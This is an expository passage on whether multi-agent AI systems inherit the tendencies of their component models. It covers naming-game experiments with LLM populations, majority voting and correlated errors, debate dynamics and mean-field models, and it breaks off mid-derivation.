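# Whether an AI system made of many parts inherits the tendencies of its parts

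## Parts, wholes and tendencies: what is being asked

Many AI systems now consist of several models working together. Some are groups of agents that exchange messages, some are chains in which one model rewrites or checks another's output, and some are panels that vote on an answer. Developers can test each model by itself, which takes fewer resources than testing the whole system. It is less clear when a tendency found in the parts, or its absence, carries over to the whole.

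An experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) shows the difficulty. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to choose between two equally valuable letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials with no history, the model answered M 5,079 times, close enough to half that a standard statistical test detected no preference. The researchers then formed groups of 24 copies of the model. In each round, two randomly chosen copies each named a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they differed. Each copy could see its own last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

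The copies in each group settled on a single letter, as expected, since matching earned points. But all 40 groups settled on M. If the copies had been neutral in every respect, about half of the groups should have settled on Q, and all 40 would settle on M roughly once in a trillion attempts.

Other models gave weaker results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered M 5,016 times in 10,000 when alone, and its groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a group bias.

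### Agents and the systems that contain them

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a score to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If candidate *i* has score *w<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

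$$P(i) = \frac{e^{w_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two words are possible and their scores differ by 1. The model produces the higher-scoring word 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 (the value in the experiment above), 73 percent at temperature 1, and 62 percent at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero it produces that word almost always, however small the difference in scores. Temperature therefore changes how strongly the model favors one word over the other, but not which word it favors, and a measurement of this tendency means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

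An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over several steps, usually by keeping a memory and calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The agents in the letter experiment were very simple, each with a prompt, a short memory and one letter of output. Two agents that run on the same model are the same program and differ only in their prompts, which hold their instructions, memories and the messages they have received. A group is homogeneous if all its agents run on the same model and settings, and mixed if they run on different models or settings.

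There are three common ways of putting such components together:

- In a **voting ensemble**, several models answer the same question separately and a rule, often a simple majority, turns their answers into one.
- In a **pipeline**, each module works on the output of the one before it. One module might retrieve documents, a second draft a reply and a third filter the draft.
- **Interacting agents** see some of each other's outputs and respond to them, often over many rounds.

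*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of failures that appear only in groups, uses a similar division. Its settings include collective decisions, chains in which later agents see only what earlier ones produced, and competition over shared resources such as computing power or market share. Commercial systems often combine these types.

The types differ in how closely a component's situation inside the system resembles its situation during testing. Members of a voting ensemble do not affect one another before the vote, so each behaves as it did alone. The second module of a pipeline may receive inputs that its testers never tried. When agents interact, their inputs keep changing because of the agents' own earlier actions.

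### What can happen to a tendency

A component or system has a directional tendency if, under stated conditions, it produces one kind of outcome more often than the alternative. For example, a model has a directional tendency if it recommends the more expensive of two equally good products in 60 percent of cases. An isolation test measures a component with no other component acting on it. A system-level tendency is a directional tendency in the output of the combined system.

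For a system to inherit a tendency from its parts, it must have a tendency in the same direction as theirs, and it must have it because they do. Suppose one model in a pipeline drafts letters in a formal style and a final module rewrites everything formally. The output would have been just as formal after a casual draft, so the system shares the first model's tendency but doesn't inherit it from that model.

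The table lists the possible results, with invented percentages. Each percentage is the share of cases where the outcome is option A rather than option B.

| Result | Each component alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 60% | 60% |
| Weakened | 60% | 53% |
| Amplified | 60% | 95% |
| Induced | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed | 60% | 20% |

A tendency can weaken until it reaches 50 percent, at which point the system no longer has it. For interacting agents, the two columns often count different things. The first is a share of single answers, and the second is a share of whole runs, each ending in one group decision. A run in which all 24 agents say M counts as one observation about the group, not 24.

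The last three rows of the table all have real examples. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the letter experiment to pairs of socially loaded words and found amplification, induction and reversal, depending on the model and the pair. They call these outcomes "misalignment", meaning a mismatch between what the agents lean towards individually and what the group settles on, rather than a conflict with human values.

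Which row a case belongs in depends partly on the precision of the isolation test. A count of 5,079 in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of exactly half, which would make the group result an induction, and with a rate of nearly 52 percent, which would make it a very large amplification. The older model Llama-3-70B-Instruct is even harder to classify. Alone, it answered M 2,435 times in 5,000, slightly under half, but all 40 of its groups settled on M. The case is a reversal if that small deficit was real.

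Flint Ashery and colleagues addressed part of this problem with another test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used pairs of random character strings, read the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, and kept only pairs for which the probabilities were within one percentage point of even. The groups were still biased. A preference too small for the test to exclude could still have contributed, and the section on conformity covers how much a group can amplify a slight preference.

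### When reasoning from part to whole is sound

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. The reverse mistake, from whole to parts, is the fallacy of division. Aristotle discussed both in *Sophistical Refutations*.

Both usually rest on an ambiguity in how people speak about groups. "The agents in this system are unbiased" can mean that each agent is unbiased on its own, which logicians call the distributive reading, or that the agents together produce unbiased results, which they call the collective reading. The 24 copies of Llama-3.1 passed a test of the first kind and failed one of the second, and the two results are consistent.

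Division also causes trouble in practice. Imagine a hiring system that averages the scores of two models, one of which favours applicants from large firms while the other favours applicants from small firms to the same degree. An audit of the system finds no bias. An auditor who concluded that both models were neutral would be wrong, and the company would discover the error when it replaced one of them.

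Neither fallacy means that the inference always fails. Every part of a car has mass, so the car has mass, and nobody needs to weigh the car to find that out. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, a philosophical analysis of when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, ties this kind of case to four conditions. In simplified form:

1. Exchanging parts for others of the same kind leaves the property of the whole unchanged.
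2. Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount.
3. Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces makes no difference.
4. The parts do not strengthen or inhibit one another's contributions.

Mass meets all four conditions. The group biases above meet the first, at least in homogeneous groups, where the copies are interchangeable. They do not meet the second, because adding agents can change the direction of a bias as well as its size. For the pair "straight" and "gay", Flint and colleagues found that a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight", and that this reversed towards "gay" only in groups of six or more.

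Even for a property as simple as mass, the exact claim matters. Every part of the car weighs less than a tonne, but the car may well weigh more. Safety claims about components often set this kind of upper limit on an error rate. If a message must pass fifty filters, each of which wrongly blocks 1 percent of messages, and the errors are independent, the system wrongly blocks about 40 percent.

Whether a system inherits its parts' tendencies depends largely on how the parts are combined. Suppose a system picks one of its components at random for each request and returns that component's answer. If every component produces option A more than half of the time on such requests, so does the system, because an average of numbers above 50 percent is also above 50 percent. In this case, the inference from parts to whole is as safe as the one about mass. It is no longer safe once the components can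 respond to one another, since the rates measured in isolation may no longer apply. The main task is to find out which properties and which ways of combining parts permit the inference.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers and scientists often call a property emergent when the whole has it and the parts lack it. The word covers at least two ideas, and only one of them matters for the kind of AI system discussed here.

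The philosopher Mark Bedau defined the more modest idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule governing the parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting arrangement and any chance events along the way. Simulation here means working through the parts' interactions step by step, and no formula gives the answer faster.

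Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, expands very irregularly. The rule determines whether it will grow forever, but the only way to find out is to run the pattern, which stops growing after 1,103 steps. Under a different rule, which makes every cell alive at the next step whatever happened before, anyone can immediately predict the grid's whole future, and nothing emerges. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau attributes the difficulty of prediction to context. If a part's behaviour depends on its neighbours, knowing how it behaves alone is not enough to predict how it will behave in every setting.

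Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and he classes the patterns in cellular automata such as the Game of Life as weakly emergent.

The AI cases in the following sections are of the weak kind, and there is direct evidence of this for the word experiments. An agent that remembers up to five rounds, each with four possible pairs of words, has 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities for every state, then simulated groups from the stored figures without running the model again. The simulated groups closely matched groups of live models. The group's bias therefore follows from how one model responds to different histories, together with the rule that pairs the agents.

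This also limits what "absent from the parts" can mean. The isolation test covered only the empty memory state, one of 1,365. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a far stricter standard, set by the British philosopher C. D. Broad in 1925, that the features of an emergent whole cannot be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. The groups of language models do not meet that standard, because a tester with the full set of responses from a single model could have predicted the bias, though only by running the simulation.

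Bedau treats the need for simulation as a matter of degree. This helps here because, for very large groups, Flint and colleagues also found equations that predict the outcome without following each agent. Berenstain disputes the definition itself, arguing in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need for simulation is not enough and that the state of the whole must also have a description much shorter than a list of what each part is doing. A group in which everyone says M easily meets this second condition.

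### Tendency and capability

A capability is something a system can do, while a tendency is what it does more often than the alternative when both are open to it. In the letter experiment, all four models had the capability to coordinate, and their groups reached agreement. Their tendencies differed. Groups of two of the models agreed on M in all 40 runs, groups of the third in 36, and groups of Claude in 26.

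The same way of combining parts can affect a system's abilities and its tendencies differently. Consider a system that sends each request to seven copies of a model and passes on the first usable result. If each copy has a 30 percent chance of writing a working program, and the system can recognise a working program, the system's chance of success is 92 percent. Suppose also that each copy declines a certain harmful request 90 percent of the time. The chance that all seven decline is 48 percent, so the system complies slightly more often than it refuses, even though each copy usually refuses. Both calculations assume that the copies succeed and fail independently, but copies of one model often fail on the same things, so the real effects would probably be smaller.

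Much of the research that compares groups of agents with single agents concerns capability. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration (2026)* compares teams with single agents across 260 configurations, holding the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. It concludes that collaboration can stop helping once models are capable enough. A developer can use such results to decide whether to use a team, but they don't show whether the team has the same tendencies as its agents, which has to be measured separately.

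## Averaging and voting: when the whole does take after its parts

The simplest way to combine models is to let each one answer alone and then pool the answers. Each model behaves as it would in isolation, so any difference between the system's tendency and theirs must come from the pooling rule or from how their errors coincide.

### The error of an average

Suppose *N* models each estimate the same number, such as the cost of a repair. Each estimate is the true cost plus a shared bias *b* and a random error. The random errors average zero over many repairs and have variance *s*², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*.

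The average of the *N* estimates still contains the whole of *b*. The variance of its random part is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*², divided by *N*²:

$$\frac{Ns^2 + N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

The expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance:

$$b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

Adding models shrinks only the term (1 − *r*)/*N*. The bias stays, and so does the random error that the models have in common.

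Suppose several models estimate repairs 2 percent too high on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 percent. One such model overestimates 58 percent of repairs, while the average of 100 models with independent errors overestimates 98 percent. Averaging reduces the expected squared error from 104 to 5, but most of the remaining error is bias. Because the bias stays at 2 percent, the tendency would appear preserved in a test that measured its size but amplified in one that counted overestimates. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 models would overestimate 64 percent of repairs, and adding more models would hardly change that.

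When the models have different biases, the average of their outputs has the mean of those biases. This is why the hiring system in the previous section was neutral.

### Majority votes

Voting has a similar effect. The basic result dates from 1785 and comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. Suppose an odd number *N* of voters choose between A and B, and each chooses A with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that A wins is

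$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters choose independently and each is more likely than not to choose A, the probability that the majority chooses A rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter chooses A 60 percent of the time, A wins about 75 percent of the time with 11 voters and 98 percent with 101. If each voter chooses A less than half the time, the probability falls towards 0. At 40 percent, A wins about 25 percent of the time with 11 voters and 2 percent with 101.

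Voting amplifies a very small lean slowly as copies are added. Llama-3.1 chose the letter M in 50.8 percent of its isolated answers. At that rate, a vote among 25 independent copies would choose M about 53 percent of the time, and reaching 98 percent would take roughly 17,000 copies. The interacting groups of 24 settled on M in all 40 runs, so something other than voting must explain most of their preference for M.

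With more than two options, the most popular one can win without the support of half the voters. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote almost always picks the option that each voter is most likely to choose, however small its lead. (Votes that compare options two at a time can run in a circle, which matters for the later question of whether a group has coherent goals.)

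The theorem applies to each question separately, and an overall score can hide large differences between questions. Suppose 40 percent of a test's questions are easy, and each copy of a model is right 90 percent of the time on those and 40 percent of the time on the rest. A single copy scores 60 percent. A vote among 101 copies makes the likelier result on each question, right or wrong, even more likely. The vote gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the others wrong, so the overall score drops to 41 percent.

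### How often different models make the same mistake

Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so votes are seldom independent. Developers sometimes mix models from different companies, hoping they will fail on different questions. Recent measurements suggest this helps less than one might expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same one 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different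 developers.

The overlap can be larger in specialised fields. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The variance formula gives a way to express such overlap as a number of votes. The variance of an average of *N* correlated errors equals that of *N*<sub>eff</sub> independent ones, where

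$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

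The average judge was right on 67.5 percent of the items and the panel on 72.0 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Voting therefore amplified the judges' lean towards the right answer, but not by much. It also passed on their shared tendency to answer "contradiction" too often, which accounted for about half of the errors that all nine made together.

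The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, almost the same as the panel. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli picked the best judge using the same answers, while a user would have to choose one in advance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast real events, which makes their three forecasts equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Earlier research on human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on other questions. Some of this correlation comes from the events, because two forecasters who both put the chance of an event at 50 percent will miss by the same amount, in the same direction, whatever happens.

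Less correlated errors do not help much if each model is often wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim as

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the models' separate error rates on false claims. If both rates are 20 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors only from about 10 percent to 8 percent. The two correlations are real averages, the first for pairs of models from one family and the second for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues obtained them from 15 models by training classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Shared errors were 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With a second type of classifier, they were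 slightly higher across families than within them.

The correlations between every pair of models do not determine how a vote will turn out. Suppose two systems each have three models. Each model chooses A 60 percent of the time, and when the three disagree, each is equally likely to be the one outvoted. In both systems, any two models both choose A in 40 percent of cases, a correlation of about 0.17.

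| Models choosing A | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 20% |
| Two | 0% | 60% |
| One | 60% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 20% |
| **A wins the vote** | **40%** | **80%** |

The first system leans towards B although every member leans towards A.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a related result about questions that every model gets wrong. No rule that selects one of the models' answers can get such a question right, and pairwise correlations do not determine how common these questions are. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17. That is about 5 percent, more than twice what standard statistical models predict from the pairwise correlations, but with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

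### Debate before the vote

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds before a final vote. Although the agents now influence one another, Choi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an agent's tendency stays the same on average. Their model works as follows:

1. Each agent has a positive number for every possible answer. Its probability of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the total.
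2. All agents answer, and each agent counts the answers of its neighbours. These are the agents whose answers it can see, including itself.
3. Each agent adds the counts to its numbers, and the next round begins.

Let *p* be an agent's probability of giving the correct answer, *S* the total of its numbers and *n* the number of its neighbours. Its number for the correct answer is then *pS*. If the neighbours' average probability is also *p*, the agent will count *np* correct answers on average, so its expected probability in the next round is

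$$\frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p$$

This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. For example, suppose five identical agents all see one another's answers, and each starts with the number 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If all five answer correctly, the probability rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. The average over all possible results, weighted by their likelihood, is exactly 0.6.

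Identical agents that all see one another always meet the condition. Agents in a line may not meet it, because those at the ends see fewer answers and their probabilities drift apart. In a mixed group where everyone sees everyone, individual agents can drift, but the group's average stays constant in expectation if all agents start with the same total.

A vote can become less accurate even when the average stays constant. In the example, a vote among the five agents is right 68.3 percent of the time before any debate and 66.7 percent after one round. It drops because a run of wrong answers now pulls all five agents in the same direction.

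The experiments fit this picture fairly well. For each of two small models, Choi and colleagues had five copies debate one another on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when every copy saw all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
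| Vote after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Debate did beat voting on some benchmarks, including medical questions for Qwen. Which one scores higher also depends on how software extracts the final answer from an agent's text. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 94 percent with voting alone and 89 percent with debate. With an extraction method from earlier research, it scored 67 percent with voting alone and 75 percent with debate.

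The evidence for the martingale is weaker. The average accuracy of individual agents was nearly flat from the first round of debate to the fifth on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 percent. The largest change may have come earlier, since Qwen answered 81 percent of arithmetic questions correctly when alone and 54 percent in the first round of debate. If the two figures are comparable, reading other agents' answers made Qwen considerably less accurate at arithmetic, which the theorem does not predict.

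### What gives a debate a direction

The theorem assumes that agents only count answers, but some agents can also tell a good argument from a bad one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the model for each agent's critique of what it has read. On average, an agent's accuracy rises if its critique favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent already did, and falls if the critique favours it less strongly. The second case could explain the results on formal logic.

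The gains from good critique shrink over successive rounds. Each round adds to the agent's total, so the same critique moves the agent less, and the guaranteed improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material and start to make the same mistakes, which lowers the effective number of votes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why many debates improve at first and then get worse.

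Confidence can also steer a debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and take other agents' scores into account. If correct answers tend to get higher scores, the group drifts towards them. Language models are often confident when wrong, so the researchers first trained theirs to give accurate scores.

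They also started some debates from a more varied set of answers. This doesn't change the updating rule, but it makes it more likely that at least one of the starting answers is correct. Their proof that this helps assumes that more distinct answers make success more likely. That may not hold for easy questions, where more variety would replace correct answers with wrong ones. On six benchmarks, their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting.

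Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate is more accurate than an initial majority vote, which seems to contradict the martingale theorem. In their model, each answer reflects some interpretation of the question, and agents use one another's answers to infer which interpretation is right. Their proof requires that at least one initial answer fit the true interpretation better than any other, and that the answers be independent once the interpretation is fixed.

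The theorems differ mainly in how agents treat what they read. Hu's agents weigh an answer by how well it fits each interpretation, whereas Choi's agents count every answer once. The independence assumption is hard to reconcile with the measurements of shared errors. A single correct answer also seems a weak basis for such a general result, because several answers that fit the same wrong interpretation could outweigh it. Hu and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. Compared with voting, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 77.8 to 81.8 percent on a test of judging answers, but lowered that of Llama 3.1-8B from 81.8 to 74.0 percent on a reasoning test.

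*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats the two theorems as descriptions of different situations, one in which debate is neutral and one in which it corrects errors. In its system, a lead model consults others only when it is uncertain of its answer, which keeps compute to about 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Some debates do more than redistribute the answers the models started with. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models gave each other feedback once, and both became more accurate in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7 percent on average. If they had only counted answers, the stronger model should have lost accuracy as the weaker one gained it.

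On questions of opinion, debate may hardly change models' positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8, debate 50 political and social questions. Friendly or hostile instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but their final choices matched their initial ones in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons. Small changes can still add up over many rounds if they all go the same way, as the section on conformity explains.

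### Conditions for inheritance

A pooled system reliably leans the same way as its components only if the pooling rule is monotone, meaning that switching one component from B to A never switches the result from A to B. Averages and majority votes are monotone, but a brainstorming tool that returns the least common of five answers is not. If each component independently chooses A 60 percent of the time, the tool returns A only 38 percent of the time.

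The rule must also treat the two options alike. A system that approves a request only when all five reviewers approve it is monotone, but if each reviewer independently approves 60 percent of requests, the system approves 8 percent. If the rule meets both conditions and the components are independent, a system whose components all lean towards A will also lean towards A. This is because the system would be even if every component were even, and making a component more likely to choose A never makes the system less likely to choose it.

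Components are independent only if they do not react to one another. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to identify which part of their own system had caused a failure. When the agents assessed themselves independently before voting, their votes beat a single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When they read each other's assessments first, they tended to blame the same part, often the wrong one.

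Components that never interact can still make the same mistakes, so a developer also needs to know how their errors coincide. The developer can find out without running the combined system, by giving each component the same questions separately, recording the answers to each question and applying the voting rule to the records. Overall percentages and pairwise correlations are not enough, since the two three-model systems above match on both but lean in opposite directions.

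## Shared conventions: how neutral agents produce a biased group

Agents' recorded answers are enough to predict the result of a vote, but not what a group will do when its agents react to one another, because each agent's next answer then depends on what it has already seen. The best-studied case is the experiment with the letters Q and M, a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a group without a leader agrees on a word.

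### The rules of the game

In the language-model version, randomly paired agents each name one of two words and remember their last five meetings. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. They get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

The prompt describes 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, although the partner usually changes between meetings. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that when they asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player.

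A group shows bias if the same word keeps winning when the experiment is repeated many times. Agreement alone does not show bias, as the classic naming game illustrates. In this game, which predates language models, simple programs keep lists of words. If the speaker's word is already on the hearer's list, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. These groups also settle on one word, but each word is equally likely to win.

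The *Reply* answers an objection that Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They described the game to 14 language models and found that most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. The agents might therefore be reproducing what their training data contain about such games. This could well explain why agents try to match, but not why M is chosen over Q, because both letters earn the same reward. Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the original code that narrows an agent's list of words after a match, which makes agreement easier. The later simulations by Flint and colleagues have no such rule, only the memory of five meetings, and nearly all of their groups still agree.

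### Where the preference for M comes from

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short histories of play. With no history, it chose M 50.8 percent of the time. After one meeting, it almost always kept a word that had matched and switched after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible outcomes of that meeting, it chose M 48.7 percent of the time, too close to half to show a preference. After two meetings, the average rose to 56.3 percent, far too high to be chance.

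The table shows the eight most likely two-meeting histories, each beside the same history with Q and M swapped. If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

| First two meetings | Chooses M next | Chooses Q after the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Played Q against M, then M against M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
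| Played Q against Q, then Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played M against M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

All four rows favour M. About four-fifths of the difference comes from the first row, which describes agents that failed to match, switched letters and failed again. Once such agents lean towards M, others meet M more often, match on it more often and keep it.

The preference does not depend on the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers repeated the test on the version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings of characters. The model chose one string 50.6 percent of the time with no history and 63.0 percent after one meeting. It favoured that string after all four possible outcomes of the meeting.

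Only some pairs of words produce a bias. Groups of the older Llama-3-70B-Instruct chose X over Y, and "Alice" over "Bob", in all 40 runs. They chose F over J in only 24 of 40, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Groups can also inherit a bias from their individual agents. When the same model could choose any letter of the alphabet, single agents strongly preferred A, and the groups settled on A.

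### Amplification, induction and reversal

Flint and colleagues tested the game more widely, with Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded. They took eleven word pairs from a collection of social stereotypes and simulated 1,000 groups of 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair.

Three pairs illustrate the possible results, and Llama and GPT-4o behaved the same way on each. Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference alone would suggest. Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

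Groups of agents from different models can also converge on opposite words from the same pair. When agents with an empty memory chose between "her" and "his", their preferences were nearly identical across all four models. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents then converged on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". A tester who saw only the first choices would have had no reason to expect different results.

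The strength of the group bias also varied by model. For each pair, Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups of this size showed only mild biases. Phi-4 groups came closest to a classic naming game in which the programs have a fixed preference for one word, though they still departed from it strongly on five of the eleven pairs. In that game, interaction can amplify a preference but cannot create or reverse one. Creating or reversing a preference seems to require agents whose preference changes with their history, as Llama's does in the table above.

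### How the outcome depends on group size

For every model and word pair, the winning word became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9 percent of runs with three agents, 72.0 percent with ten, 98.1 percent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. If neutral agents voted instead, each word would win 50 percent of the time at any group size.

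The group size at which the outcome becomes nearly certain differs enormously. Two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" reach the same result every time. When QwQ agents choose between "Black" and "White", the result varies from run to run until the group has about 10,000 members. A larger group can also favour a different word, as when Llama's preference switches from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more.

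In small groups, the first few choices often decide which word wins. A word that gets ahead by chance soon fills most agents' memories, so the winner largely reflects what agents prefer before they have any history. In larger groups, no early run of luck is big enough to decide the outcome. Agents keep meeting while competing words are still in use, so the way they respond to mixed histories has time to affect the result.

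*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) gives a simple mathematical version of this argument. In the model, *N* agents take turns as speaker and listener, and each listener moves its probabilities a fraction *α* of the way towards the word it hears. One message therefore moves the group's average by at most *α*/*N*. Over *N* messages, a consistent preference moves the average by an amount proportional to *α*, however large the group is. The random part of the agents' choices partly cancels out, leaving a variance proportional to *α*²/*N*. So a weak preference is more likely to decide the outcome in a larger group, and less likely if agents adapt strongly to each message.

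Tanaka also ran the game with GPT-4o agents that named an object "Dog" or "Cat" and received no points. With eight agents the winner varied between runs, and with 800 it was consistently "Cat". The points are therefore not necessary for the effect. (Models of magnets in physics have a comparable threshold, which the section on conformity covers.)

Above the threshold, it is doubtful whether the shared word is still a convention. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that a norm must be partly arbitrary, so that similar groups can end up with different ones, just as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. But large groups of agents running the same model always end up with the same word. They attribute this to preferences the agents acquired in training and then amplify by filling one another's memories.

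### Predicting the group from one agent's responses

Flint and colleagues could simulate such large groups because they used stored probabilities, one for each of the 1,365 memory states, instead of running a language model at every meeting. Each simulated agent looks up the probability for its current memory, uses it to draw a word, and updates its memory.

Flint and colleagues checked the method on Phi-4 with a shorter memory of three meetings. For each of the 64 possible full memories, they compared the stored probability with 1,000 answers from the model. The two differed significantly for four memories, and about three would differ by chance.

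For very large groups, even the simulation is unnecessary. Let *x<sub>k</sub>* be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*. Let *P<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. This probability follows directly from the stored responses. If each of the two agents has a 60 percent chance of saying "her", for example, both say it with probability 0.36, and the first agent's memory then gains a match on "her" and, if it was full, loses its oldest entry. The shares change according to

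$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

The sum over all pairs of states counts agents entering state *k*, and the last term counts agents leaving it. This is a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the average make-up of the group rather than to particular partners.

A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes, because arrivals balance departures in every state. The two simplest are full agreement on one word and full agreement on the other. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

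A much simpler game shows how a group can end up far from its members' first choices. Suppose that in each round every agent hears what two randomly chosen agents said in the round before. If they said the same word, it repeats that word. If they said different words, it says A with probability *c*. When a share *y* of a very large group says A, the share in the next round is

$$y^2 + 2c\,y(1-y) = y + (2c-1)\,y(1-y)$$

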